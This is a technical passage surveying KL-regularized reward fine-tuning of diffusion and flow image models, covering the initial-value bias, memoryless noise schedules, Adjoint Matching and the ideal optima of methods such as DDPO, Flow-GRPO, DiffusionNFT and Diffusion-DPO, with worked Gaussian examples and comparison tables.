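In all of these examples, the bias leaves the tuned model closer to the base model than p* is. Reward over-optimization, by contrast, usually produces high scores and little variety. If a tuned model produces nearly identical high-scoring pictures, the fixed starting noise is probably not the cause. Dandapanthula and Boffi point out that the initial-value bias partly offsets the error from estimating the soft value with a few sampled completions.

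Lowering the temperature α to compensate can cause such a loss of variety, though. Suppose the base distribution is standard normal, ρ² = 0.9, α = 1 and r(x) = −(x − a)²/2. The correct mean is a/2, but fixed-start training gives 0.09a. Lowering α to 0.1 corrects the mean but reduces the variance to 0.275 instead of the correct 0.5, so no single temperature gets both right.

The direction of the bias can also vary. Suppose α = 1 and a base model starts from A or B with equal probability. From A, it produces a broken picture with reward −10 in 99 percent of runs and a superb one with reward 2 in the rest. From B, it always produces an ordinary picture with reward 0. The tilted distribution gives A little weight, so 93 percent of its pictures are ordinary and 7 percent are superb. Fixed-start training still starts half of its runs from A, so it has to change what those runs produce. About half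 of its pictures are superb, compared with 0.5 percent for the base model. The bias here produces too much change, and the average reward is about 1.0 instead of 0.14. This requires starting points from which nearly every output is terrible, and none of the Gaussian examples has them.

### Deterministic samplers

The bias is most extreme when the sampler is an ODE. The starting noise then determines the finished sample, so the soft value of x_0 is the reward of that sample. The normalizer exp(V_0(x_0)/α) cancels exp(r(x_1)/α) exactly, so the optimum is the base model for any reward and temperature. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that naive fine-tuning of a noiseless sampler has no effect.

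The control cost leads to the same conclusion. Changing the drift by u adds α|u|²/(2σ²) per unit of time, which grows without limit as σ goes to zero. At σ = 0, the base model allows only one path from each starting point, so any model that follows a different path has infinite path KL from the base model.

Some velocity field would still let an ODE produce samples from p*, but the path KL rules that field out. If training with a penalty changes an ODE sampler, the penalty is not the path KL, and the optimum of the penalized objective need not be p*. Another option is to keep the sampler fixed and tilt the starting noise, as *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) does by training a network to modify that noise.

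### Why language models escape the bias

RLHF for language models also uses a KL penalty at each step, where a step adds one token (a word or part of a word), but it does not have this bias. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of an initial noise variable. Training a language model can change the probabilities of every random choice, including the first token. A finished text also determines the whole path that led to it, because each earlier state is the text up to that point. The path KL and the endpoint KL are therefore equal, and the optimum is the tilted distribution.

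The prompt is the closest thing a language model has to starting noise. Training does not change which prompts users send, and it tilts the answers to each prompt with a separate normalizer. This is desirable because a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Fixed-start training of a diffusion model likewise tilts the outputs separately for each noise draw, but users do not care which noise a picture came from. A text-to-image model has both a prompt and starting noise, so the bias can arise for every prompt.

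### How the equivalence loses its conditions

KL-regularized fine-tuning samples from p* when the penalty is an endpoint KL. Diffusion methods usually penalize the path KL instead, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that this can lead to the initial-value bias.

The substitution makes the penalty stricter, which can move the optimum unless some sampler that produces p* has equal path and endpoint KL. This equality generally requires either a starting distribution that can change or starting noise that doesn't affect the result.

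Some papers leave out this distinction. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes denoising as a decision process that starts from the reference noise. It correctly proves that p* is the optimum of the endpoint-KL objective, but also says that existing reinforcement-learning methods aim to optimize this objective "or variants of it". A per-step penalty with fixed starting noise is a variant with a different optimum. The background appendix of *Are we really tilting?* presents the endpoint result and then a control problem with a per-step penalty, without saying there that their optima can differ, though the paper states elsewhere that X_0 and X_1 must be independent.

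Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that the initial-value bias is likely why KL penalties have seen little use in fine-tuning diffusion models. This is plausible but hard to confirm. A developer who saw only that the penalty limited the reward could easily conclude that α was too large and reduce or drop the penalty.

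## Theory: two exact remedies for the bias

The initial-value bias arises because fixed-start training gives every starting point its own normalizer. One remedy is to learn a new starting distribution that favors promising points, as the optimal sampler does. Another is to add enough noise during training that every starting point becomes equally promising.

### Learning where to start

Uehara and colleagues learn the starting distribution with ELEGANT, an algorithm that trains three networks in turn.

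The first network estimates the soft value at t = 0. The algorithm draws many starting points x_0, runs the base sampler from each and records exp(r(X_1)/α), where r(X_1) is the final reward. It then fits a function of x_0 to these values. The best fit at each x_0 is the average of exp(r(X_1)/α) over runs from that point, which is exp(V_0(x_0)/α).

The second network generates the starting noise. Its target is p_0(x_0) exp(V_0(x_0)/α)/Z, which may have several peaks, so a Gaussian with a learned mean could fit it badly. Uehara and colleagues therefore use another SDE, which runs from t = −1 to t = 0 and always begins at the same point. Before training, its injected noise turns that point into the original Gaussian noise. Training adds a drift q that maximizes

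E[V_0(X_0)] − (α/2) E[∫₋₁⁰ |q(X_t, t)|² / σ̃(t)² dt]

where σ̃ is the noise level of this extra SDE. This is fixed-start training with V_0 as the reward. It has no initial-value bias, because a single starting point has a single normalizer.

The third network is the control u. Training now draws X_0 from the second network, simulates complete paths, and differentiates the reward minus the control cost through every step. To generate a sample, the user runs the two samplers one after the other.

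In the Gaussian example with r(x) = 2x, α = 1 and ρ = 0.9, fixed-start training moved the mean to 0.38 instead of 2. The soft value is 1.8x_0 plus a constant, so the learned starting distribution has a mean of 1.8. The base sampler carries 90 percent of this shift, or 1.62, through to the finished sample, and the control adds the same 0.38, which brings the mean to 2.

The best control is σ²∇V/α from every starting point, so errors in the starting distribution do not change it. If the control is exact, the KL divergence of the finished samples from p* is therefore at most the KL divergence of the learned starting distribution from the optimal one.

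### A shortcut that is not always exact

Fitting exp(r/α) is numerically difficult when α is small. Uehara and colleagues use α = 0.005 in one of their tests, on DNA sequences. A reward of 1 then gives exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, while the largest number in the standard 32-bit format is about 3 × 10³⁸. They recommend fitting the plain reward instead, which estimates the expected reward k(x_0) from each start. Writing the final reward as k(x_0) + ε gives

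V_0(x_0) = k(x_0) + α log E_base[exp(ε/α) | X_0 = x_0]

Uehara and colleagues treat the last term as a constant, which would not affect the starting distribution. Like the expected-reward shortcut for the control, this is correct if ε has the same distribution from every start. The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, and the shortcut undervalues B. With an exact control, the results are as follows.

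| Starting distribution | Starts from B | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Based on expected reward | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Based on soft value | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

The shortcut corrects about two thirds of the third output's shortfall. It can do much worse when a start leads to a few excellent outputs and many terrible ones. In the earlier example with broken, superb and ordinary pictures, the expected reward from A is −9.88, but the soft value is −2.6. A sampler based on expected reward would start from A in 0.005 percent of runs instead of 7 percent. Superb pictures, although they have the highest reward, would then be 100 times rarer than under the base model.

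### Making the sampler forget its start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the starting distribution only moves the work elsewhere and requires an extra model. They instead leave the starting noise unchanged and remove its influence on the result.

If X_0 and X_1 are independent under the base sampler, the finished sample has the same distribution from every start. Every start then has the same soft value, α log Z, and the fixed-start optimum becomes

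p_tuned(x_0, x_1) = p_0(x_0) p_base(x_1) exp(r(x_1)/α) / Z = p_0(x_0) p*(x_1)

The finished samples therefore follow p*. In the two-state example, independence would mean that A and B both lead to the three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Tilting these probabilities gives 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65 for either state.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call a sampler with this property memoryless. For the simple blend (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1, they use the noise level

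σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

This makes σ about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.14 at t = 0.99. With this schedule, the sampler exactly reverses a process that gradually adds noise to a finished sample. Given X_1, the state X_t has the same distribution as tX_1 plus (1 − t) times independent Gaussian noise, so the state at t = 0 is independent of X_1. The ODE sampler also has the right distribution at each time, but it does not link X_t to X_1 in this way.

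For diffusion models, the corresponding schedule is the one in DDPM, the original noisy sampler. Many users have since moved to DDIM. Both DDIM and flow models usually run without noise, so developers have to add noise for fine-tuning.

The schedule also determines how the KL penalty applies to the network. The extra drift is twice the change in velocity, so

path KL = E_tuned[∫₀¹ t/(1 − t) · |v_tuned(X_t, t) − v_base(X_t, t)|² dt]

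The same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1.

### Which schedules are memoryless

Other schedules can also make X_0 and X_1 independent. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues write σ² as 2(1 − t)/t + χ(t) and prove that the sampler is memoryless exactly when

t′ · exp(−∫ χ(s) / (2(1 − s)²) ds) → 0 as t′ → 0

where the integral runs from t′ to any fixed later time. This is their condition specialized to the simple blend.

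For the family σ(t) = a√((1 − t)/t), where a = √2 gives the schedule above, χ(s) = (a² − 2)(1 − s)/s and the left side of the condition shrinks in proportion to t′^(a²/2). The same rate follows from the drift near t = 0. The state there is almost pure Gaussian noise, so its score is about −x and the drift contains the term −a²x/(2t). By a later time t, this term shrinks a displacement made at time t′ by the factor (t′/t)^(a²/2). Any a above zero therefore satisfies the condition as t′ → 0, but the displacement fades slowly when a is small.

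Real samplers cannot reach this limit because the noise level is infinite at t = 0. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian, the reward is linear, and sampling begins at t′ = 0.025, the length of one step in a 40-step sampler.

| Noise scale a | Correlation between start and finished sample | Share of the correct shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 83% |
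| 0.3 | 0.85 | 28% |

At a = 0.7, sampling would have to begin at about t′ = 0.0000003 for the result to depend as little on the starting point as it does at a = 1.41. A schedule can therefore be memoryless in theory and still leave a noticeable bias in practice.

### Switching to a deterministic sampler

Developers usually want to train with noise but generate images with an ODE, which needs fewer steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the tuned network works at every noise level, including zero (the ODE), only if training used exactly σ² = 2(1 − t)/t, rather than just any memoryless noise schedule.

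The reason is that one network supplies both the velocity and the score. If training changes the velocity by Δv, the usual formula changes the score by tΔv/(1 − t). With σ = a√((1 − t)/t), the SDE's drift then changes by (1 + a²/2)Δv. At the optimum this must equal the control, so

(1 + a²/2) Δv = σ² ∇V/α

An ODE that samples from p* needs Δv = ½σ²∇V/α, by the conversion formula of Dandapanthula and Boffi. The network's change in velocity is 4/(2 + a²) times this, so the two match only when a² = 2. At a = 0.7, the network's change is 1.6 times what the ODE needs. In the Gaussian example with r(x) = 2x, if sampling starts early enough that the noisy sampler's output doesn't depend on its starting point, the noisy sampler would produce the correct mean of 2, but the ODE would produce a mean of 3.2.

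This restriction applies to reusing the network unchanged. A developer who trains with another memoryless schedule can still recover the control from the network and apply the conversion formula to that control.

### Adjoint Matching

The right schedule ensures that the optimum is p*, but training still has to find that optimum. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose an algorithm called Adjoint Matching, which requires a reward with a usable gradient. It repeats four steps:

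1. Run the current tuned model from Gaussian noise with the memoryless schedule, and store the path.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at the finished sample, g_1 = ∇r(X_1)/α.
3. Carry this gradient backward along the path by solving dg_t/dt = −(∇b(X_t, t))ᵀ g_t, where b is the drift of the base sampler.
4. Adjust the network so that its control u(X_t, t) moves closer to σ(t)² g_t, by reducing the sum over time steps of |u/σ − σg_t|².

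The vector g_t measures how much a small displacement at time t would change the final reward, in units of α, assuming that only the base drift responds to the displacement. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call it the lean adjoint and define it with the opposite sign. Step 4 treats the path and the vectors g_t as fixed data, so the update is an ordinary least-squares regression.

In the earlier Gaussian example with σ = 3, r(x) = x and α = 1, the base drift is −4.5x. Step 2 gives g_1 = 1, and step 3 gives g_t = exp(−4.5(1 − t)). The regression target 9g_t equals the optimal control on every path. In an image model, g_t varies from path to path, and the regression averages over the paths that pass through similar states.

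The lean adjoint leaves out part of the true gradient. A displacement at time t also changes the later controls and the penalty on them, which adds the term (∇u)ᵀ(g_t − u/σ²) to the backward equation. At the optimum, the average of g_t from each state is u/σ², so this term averages to zero. Dropping it saves computation and removes a source of noise.

Away from the optimum, dropping the term changes the direction of training, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had to check where training could stop. Suppose it stops at some control û, meaning that no small change in û would reduce the regression loss for the current paths. Then û/σ² equals the average of g_t from each state. The missing term therefore averages to zero under û, and the lean adjoint has the same average as the full one. So û equals σ²/α times the gradient of its own expected future payoff, which is the reward minus the remaining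 control costs. This expected payoff satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution is unique, so û is the optimal control.

The theorem rules out false stopping points only when the optimization is over all possible controls. A network with limited capacity may still have them, and the theorem does not show that training converges.

### What the exact method costs

Each training path needs many steps because the early noise is strong, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use 40. They replace 1/t with 1/(t + 0.025) in the formula for σ² to avoid dividing by zero. Even so, the first step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 1 for the starting noise.

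In theory, the noisy sampler and the ODE produce the same pictures from the base model on average, but forty steps are too few to make them equivalent. The base model's ClipScore, which measures how well pictures match their captions, was 24.2 with the noisy sampler's memoryless schedule and 28.3 with the ODE. Training therefore simulates a noticeably worse sampler than the one most users will run.

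Solving the backward equation requires differentiating the base network at each of the 40 steps. With 40 images per update, 1,000 updates took about 43 hours on two A100 GPUs.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues make two further compromises that depart from the theory. The memoryless noise level is close to zero near t = 1, which leaves the model little room to change its last steps, so they increase the noise there slightly to make training much faster. They also cap the loss at each time step, so any term above the cap contributes no gradient. Almost all terms from the last ten steps fall below the cap, but only about a quarter of those from the first ten do.

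The early steps therefore receive little training, which may matter more for the ODE than for the noisy sampler. With standard Gaussian data and a linear reward, the first quarter of sampling contributes 32 percent of the total shift in the ODE but only 10 percent in the noisy sampler, where later noise erases most of its effect. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that the last quarter of the steps mattered most for performance, and their tuned models still beat the baselines on most measures with either sampler.

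### A derivation from control theory

Adjoint Matching began as a heuristic simplification that its inventors justified afterward. In *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026) derive it from a standard result in control theory.

For systems without noise, Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that an optimal control must satisfy. The method of successive approximations is a classical algorithm for searching for such a control. It repeatedly simulates the system forward, solves an equation backward for a vector p_t that measures the value of small displacements, and at each point chooses the control that best balances its immediate cost against the value of the displacement it causes.

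With noise, the backward equation gains a random term q_t dB_t. The coefficient q_t is unknown and depends on the second derivatives of the value function, which take a lot of computation for an image model. Domingo-Enrich and Han show that the lean adjoint removes the need to compute q_t because its average, given what has happened up to time t, is p_t. Training on the Adjoint Matching loss therefore follows the same direction as a continuous version of successive approximations. This explains why the simplified gradient is a sensible direction even far from the optimum.

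The derivation also extends the critical-point theorem to other convex control costs and to drifts that depend on the control in more complicated ways. The derivation requires the noise level to depend only on time, as it does in standard image models, but some newer generative models use noise that depends on the state. In tests on processes with state-dependent noise, the lean adjoint gave visibly worse controls and final distributions than a version that kept the noise terms the lean adjoint omits.

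Convergence remains unproved. Even without noise, successive approximations can diverge when the control changes too much between rounds. Domingo-Enrich and Han suggest limiting the size of each update.

### How noisy the training signal is

*A Unified Perspective on Fine-Tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) compares Adjoint Matching with methods that learn the score of p* directly. These methods train on noised samples from p*, as in ordinary pretraining, so they need a way to obtain those samples first. Each method's loss splits into a part that depends on the network's error and a variance term that adds noise to the gradient.

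For Adjoint Matching, the variance term is at most

(s²/2α²) E_base[|∇r(X_1)|²]

if the base density is at least as sharply peaked everywhere as a Gaussian with standard deviation s. Halving α quadruples this bound, so a stronger push toward reward can make training much noisier.

When the time weights make the error part equal to the path KL, the variance term is infinite for both the usual pretraining target and a target based on the gradient of log p*. A weighted average of these two targets has finite variance under all three blending schedules in the comparison. Other time weights can avoid the infinite variance, but the loss then no longer measures the path KL.

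The same condition on the base density limits the size of the lean adjoint. For standard Gaussian data and the simple blend, g_t equals g_1 times t/((1 − t)² + t²). Going backward from t = 1, this factor rises from 1 to about 1.2, then falls to zero at the noisy end. This seems to conflict with the claim in the original Adjoint Matching paper that g_t grows roughly exponentially going backward.

The condition probably explains the difference. It allows only one peak, whereas image distributions have many, and a small early displacement can determine which kind of image is generated. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo argue that the bound should still describe typical behavior, because paths spend most of their time in regions where the condition holds locally. The capping of the loss suggests that the bound does not describe early steps. In the Gaussian case, σ(t)g_t has the same size at t and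 at 1 − t, so early terms should be no larger than late ones, but in the original image experiments most early terms exceeded the cap and almost no late ones did.

### A cheaper route to the same optimum

Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, trace both main costs, the long noisy simulation and the backward equation, to the network inside the base drift. They replace the base process with one whose drift is a simple multiple of x and whose finished samples follow a Gaussian distribution p_ref. To keep the same target, they change the reward term from r(x)/α to

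r(x)/α + log p_base(x) − log p_ref(x)

Tilting p_ref by the exponential of this sum gives p_base(x) exp(r(x)/α), as before. Shin and colleagues prove that the optimal distribution over whole paths is also the same as in Adjoint Matching.

With a linear drift, the backward equation has a closed-form solution, so g_t is g_1 times a known function of t. The algorithm also avoids the noisy simulation by generating a finished sample X_1 with a few ODE steps and then adding fresh noise to X_1 to get X_t. This is valid at the optimum, because the optimal sampler preserves the base model's bridges, but a partly trained sampler may not preserve them. The optimal control is therefore a fixed point of the algorithm, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. In the paper's text-to-image tests, training converged up to four times faster than with Adjoint Matching, with similar or better scores on most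 measures.

The new reward term requires the gradient of log p_base at a finished sample, where the network's estimates are unreliable. Shin and colleagues instead use the score at the noisier state X_t, and they acknowledge that this introduces a bias when t is far from 1. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian, p_ref matches them and the reward is zero. The correct control is zero, but the substitute pushes samples toward the origin on average at every time between 0 and 1, which would make them less varied. The proof of equivalence covers the exact gradient but not this approximation.

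## Theory: what other fine-tuning methods converge to

Most fine-tuning methods do not use the memoryless objective of Adjoint Matching. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any sampler, the distribution each method would converge to depends on its penalty, how much the starting noise influences the result, and which model serves as the prior.

### Methods with no penalty

DDPO is a reinforcement-learning method that treats each denoising step as a decision and makes steps more likely if they led to above-average rewards. ReFL and DRaFT pass the gradient of the reward back through the denoising process. In their basic form, all three maximize only the average reward, so to get a usable model, training has to stop before the model collapses onto the highest-scoring outputs.

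Stopping early does not generally give a tilted distribution. In the three-output example, suppose the probabilities are a softmax of one adjustable score per output. The first two outputs have equal rewards, but ordinary gradient ascent lowers the score of the more common one faster. When the third output reaches 0.65, its probability under p* at α = 0.5, the other two have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15, compared with 0.22 and 0.13 under p*. Their odds have fallen from 1.7 to 1.3, whereas tilting would have left them unchanged.

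Training with a natural gradient, which measures the size of each update by KL divergence, would instead pass through the distributions p_base exp(s r), where s is the training time. Stopping at s = 1/α would give exactly p*. Standard optimizers for large networks do not follow this path.

### Per-step KL penalties

DPOK adds a KL penalty at each denoising step to an objective like DDPO's. With the original starting noise, DPOK's optimum is therefore the fixed-start distribution, which is close to p* only if the sampler injects about as much noise as DDPM does. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) removes the discrepancy in theory by treating the choice of starting noise as one more step to control, but a sampler that always starts from standard Gaussian noise cannot take this step.

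Flow models need added noise before such methods apply, because an ODE has no random steps to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, use the family of noise levels compared earlier:

σ(t) = a√((1 − t)/t)

For each prompt, they generate a group of images, subtract the group's mean reward from each image's reward, and divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They use 10 denoising steps in training and 40 for the final images.

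Per unit of time, their KL penalty equals

½ (a/2 + 1/a)² · t/(1 − t) · |v_tuned − v_base|²

This equals the path KL of the memoryless schedule at a = √2, and is 1.6 times as large at a = 0.7 for the same change in velocity.

The table uses the Flow-GRPO update rule on standard Gaussian data with a linear reward and ten equal steps. The noise formula is infinite at t = 0, so the first step uses the second step's noise level. With only ten steps, the sampler's output still depends partly on its starting noise.

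| Noise scale a | Correlation between start and finished sample | Share of the correct shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 34% |

If the first step adds no noise, the correlation at a = 0.7 rises to 0.40. If the first step does add noise but the data have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the correlation is 0.53, and the mean shifts by only 72 percent of the correct amount. The initial-value bias of Flow-GRPO is therefore probably small at a = 1, noticeable at 0.7 and severe at 0.3.

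Dividing by the group's standard deviation also moves the optimum. The effective temperature becomes the KL weight times the standard deviation of the rewards, so it differs between prompts and falls as the rewards within a group become more similar. In the three-output example with a KL weight of 0.5 and large groups, the normalized reward grows faster than the penalty as the third output becomes more common. No mixture of outputs balances the two, and the third output's probability approaches 1.

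GRPO also clips large changes in step probabilities, but this does not affect the optimum if each update uses fresh samples. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that the method then reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty, for any clipping range. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains the ODE sampler without converting it to an SDE. The path-KL argument cannot determine its optimum, because any change to an ODE sampler has infinite path KL.

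### Biased KL gradients

A correct estimate of the KL divergence can still have the wrong gradient. Changing a model alters both the penalty on each sample and how often each sample appears, but training code that adds the estimate to the loss usually differentiates only the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for language models.

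The simplest estimate of the KL divergence from p to p_base averages log(p/p_base) over samples from p. When this estimate is added to the loss, its gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise to training without keeping the model close to p_base. Subtracting log(p/p_base) from the reward instead gives the correct gradient.

GRPO for language models usually puts a different estimate in the loss, w − 1 − log w with w = p_base/p. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is also biased. For a single random choice, it is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(p_base || p). The optimum is then

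p(x) = α p_base(x) / (λ − r(x))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-output example at α = 0.5, this differs from p* by less than 0.01 for every output. At α = 0.1, it leaves the two lower-scoring outputs a combined 7.8 percent, compared with 0.02 percent under p*.

Flow-GRPO avoids this error because two Gaussians with the same variance have the same KL divergence in both directions. But its penalty is still in the loss, evaluated at states the sampler has already visited. Training therefore doesn't account for how an early step affects the penalties on later ones. If training converges, it tilts each step by the expected reward under the tuned sampler, without subtracting the later KL penalties.

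In the two-state example, if training can also change the choice between A and B, the correct probability of B at α = 0.5 is 0.78. Ignoring the later penalty raises that probability to 0.84 and the frequency of the third output from 65 to 70 percent. The initial-value bias would usually shift the result in the opposite direction.

### Replacing the likelihood with a bound

Solving the formula for p* for the reward gives

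r(x) = α log(p*(x)/p_base(x)) + α log Z

The unknown Z cancels when we compare two outputs for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the model until differences in log(p/p_base) predict which output people prefer. If the probability of each choice is a logistic function of the difference in reward, and the pairs cover all outputs, the optimum is p*.

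Diffusion-DPO cannot compute these likelihoods, so it replaces each with a lower bound based on the denoising error at random noise levels. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that such approximations introduce systematic bias. With the right weight on each noise level, the bound is exact for a sampler that exactly reverses the noising process, so the bound alone need not rule out p* as the optimum. However, Diffusion-DPO also applies the logistic loss to each noise draw separately instead of to the average over draws. This raises the loss when a model's implied reward varies between draws, even if the average is correct, so p* is generally no longer the optimum.

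*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to numerical rewards. The method generates a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group mean from both the actual and the implied rewards, and minimizes the squared difference between the two centered rewards. With exact likelihoods, this would lead to the tilted distribution. The method instead uses denoising errors with equal weight at every noise level, while the likelihood requires a weight proportional to t/(1 − t). The implied reward is therefore not exactly α log(p/p_base), even at p*.

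### Deterministic adjoint matching

Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the noise from Adjoint Matching, which avoids the very large early noise of the memoryless schedule. They add a control u to the velocity of the ODE and maximize the final reward minus a cost that increases with the size of u. They acknowledge that their method does not produce exactly the tilted distribution, but they consider matching it exactly a restrictive goal for fine-tuning.

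Suppose the data are standard Gaussian and the blending schedule keeps the variance at 1, so that the base velocity is zero. With the cost (α/2)|u|², each starting point x moves in a straight line to the point y that maximizes

r(y) − (α/2)|y − x|²

For a linear reward, every point moves by the same amount, and the resulting distribution happens to equal p*. For r(x) = −x²/2 and α = 1, every point moves halfway to zero, so the variance becomes 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5. The transport penalty depends on how far samples move, whereas the endpoint KL depends on how their probabilities change.

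Guo and colleagues also test costs that grow faster than the square of the control, and they often adjust only the last few steps. If the control begins at time τ, the distribution of partly denoised states at τ is the same as in the base model. Training can then improve how each image is finished, but it cannot make promising states at τ more common.

### Retraining on selected samples

Another family of methods generates images, selects or weights them by reward, adds fresh noise to them and trains the denoiser on the result, much as in pretraining. The fresh noise is independent of the noise that produced each image, so the initial-value bias does not arise.

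GRAFT, from *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, trains on samples that pass a selection rule. If the rule accepts an output x with average probability A(x), the accepted samples follow p_base(x)A(x), up to normalization. This distribution is the optimum of the endpoint-KL objective for the reshaped reward α log A(x). With the exponential filter described earlier, A(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)/α), so the accepted samples follow p*.

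Keeping the best of M samples also tilts the base distribution. Let F(x) be the fraction of base-model outputs that score below x. If ties are negligible, the other M − 1 samples all score below x with probability F(x)^(M−1), so the reshaped reward is (M − 1)α log F(x). The paper's text has M in place of M − 1, but its general formula gives M − 1. With M = 4, an output with the median score becomes half as common. The best outputs become at most four times as common, however high their rewards, because selection depends only on how the samples rank.

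A variant called P-GRAFT selects half-denoised states by the rewards of the images they led to, and trains only the earlier, noisier part of the sampler. The base model then finishes each image. In the two-state example, ideal selection by exp(r/α) would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.78 but leave the last step unchanged. The third output would then appear in 31 percent of samples, up from 20 percent before tuning but short of the 65 percent under p*. The paper defends this compromise by arguing that noisier states are easier to learn, although their rewards are less informative.

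Weighting the loss can replace selection. If each sample has weight w = exp(r/α), the best prediction at a noisy state x is E[w u | X_t = x] / E[w | X_t = x], where u = X_1 − X_0 is the usual training target. This is the velocity of the tilted distribution. Yang and colleagues derive a weighted loss of this kind and prove that its minimizer matches the optimum of their KL-penalized problem.

### DiffusionNFT

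DiffusionNFT also trains on re-noised samples, but it changes the regression target instead of weighting the loss. Zheng and colleagues convert each reward to a number r between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that an image is good. Training moves the velocity toward good images and away from bad ones. With unlimited data, the optimum is

v_tuned − v_old = (2/β) Cov_old(r, u | X_t)

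where v_old belongs to the model that generated the samples and β is a setting. *DiffusionART* (2026) proves the covariance form of this direction. A high covariance means that a change in velocity would lead toward better images.

The covariance is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward, E_old[r | X_t]. From this, Zhu and colleagues derive that the ideal optimum is

p(x) ∝ p_old(x) exp(2r(x)/β)

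a tilt of the previous model with temperature α = β/2. The proof is not quite complete. It obtains this formula at the finished sample, where the expected reward equals the reward. At noisier times, an exact tilt needs the gradient of the soft value, but DiffusionNFT supplies the gradient of the expected reward. A sampler that follows the learned velocity from pure noise therefore does not generally end at this distribution.

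The size of the error depends on the temperature α. For standard Gaussian data and r(x) = −x²/2, ignoring the limits on r, the ODE produces a variance of exp(−1/α), while the correct variance is α/(1 + α). At α = 10, these variances are 0.905 and 0.909. At α = 1, they are 0.37 and 0.5.

Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, interpret DiffusionNFT differently. Since the reward enters its target linearly, they argue that it approximates the solution for a different penalty, the Pearson χ² divergence:

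p(x) = p_old(x) [1 + (r(x) − r̄)/γ]

Here r̄ is the average reward, γ is the penalty weight, and the bracket must not be negative. This is also a Bayesian update, but with a linear likelihood instead of an exponential one.

The linear formula is not exact for DiffusionNFT either. Li and colleagues show that the method's correction has the right direction for the linear reweighting but the wrong size at each noisy state, because it omits the division by E[w | X_t = x] that a weighted loss performs automatically. They find the same omission in FlowAWR, which uses exponential weights. The two interpretations of DiffusionNFT therefore approximate the same velocity, and they agree when the push toward reward is weak, because exp(ε) ≈ 1 + ε for small ε.

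When fine-tuning pushes strongly toward high reward, the exact χ² solution gives zero probability to every output below a threshold reward. In the three-output example with γ = 0.1, only the third output has nonzero probability, whereas under an exponential tilt all three do.

### Moving the reference

DiffusionNFT and Centered Reward Distillation repeatedly update the reference model, so each round tilts the result of the previous one. If every round reaches its exact optimum with the same reward and temperature, Zhu and colleagues show that n rounds give

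p_n(x) ∝ p_base(x) exp(n r(x)/α)

The effective temperature after n rounds is therefore α/n. In Bayesian terms, training counts the same evidence n times. Even with a penalty that looks cautious in every round, repeated training can put almost all the probability on one output. In the three-output example with α = 0.5, the third output has a probability of 0.65 after one round, 0.93 after two and 0.9998 after five.

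In practice, the reference is usually a moving average of the network's weights. Zhu and colleagues expect this to slow the accumulation without stopping it, though averaging weights does not multiply distributions exactly.

Several weak rounds can also be more accurate than one strong round. In the Gaussian example for DiffusionNFT, where the target variance is 0.5 in both cases, ten rounds at α = 10 give 0.49 and a single round at α = 1 gives 0.37. A developer can therefore use a moving reference and still target a chosen tilt by fixing the number of rounds in advance and setting the temperature to match.

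A second penalty toward a fixed model stops the accumulation. Let α be the weight of the KL penalty toward the previous model and κ the weight of the penalty toward p_base. If the current model is p_base exp(s r), up to normalization, the next round changes s to

s_new = (α s + 1)/(α + κ)

This settles at s = 1/κ. The long-run temperature is κ, whatever the value of α, which affects only the speed.

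Centered Reward Distillation includes such an anchor, but its fixed model uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, so the prior is no longer p_base. The anchor's weight also increases with each image's reward, so no single temperature describes the result.

The table compares the ideal optima. For methods with a moving reference, it describes one round.

| Method | Objective | Penalty | Starting noise | Ideal optimum |
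|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, ReFL, DRaFT | Average reward | None | Fixed distribution | Highest-scoring outputs only |
| DPOK | Average reward | KL at each step | Fixed distribution | Fixed-start optimum; p* if memoryless |
| Flow-GRPO | Reward normalized within each group | KL at each step, in the loss | Fixed distribution; influence depends on a | Generally not p* |
| Diffusion-DPO | Predict preferences between pairs | KL, implied by the loss | Fresh noise on finished images | p* with exact likelihoods; biased by the approximation |
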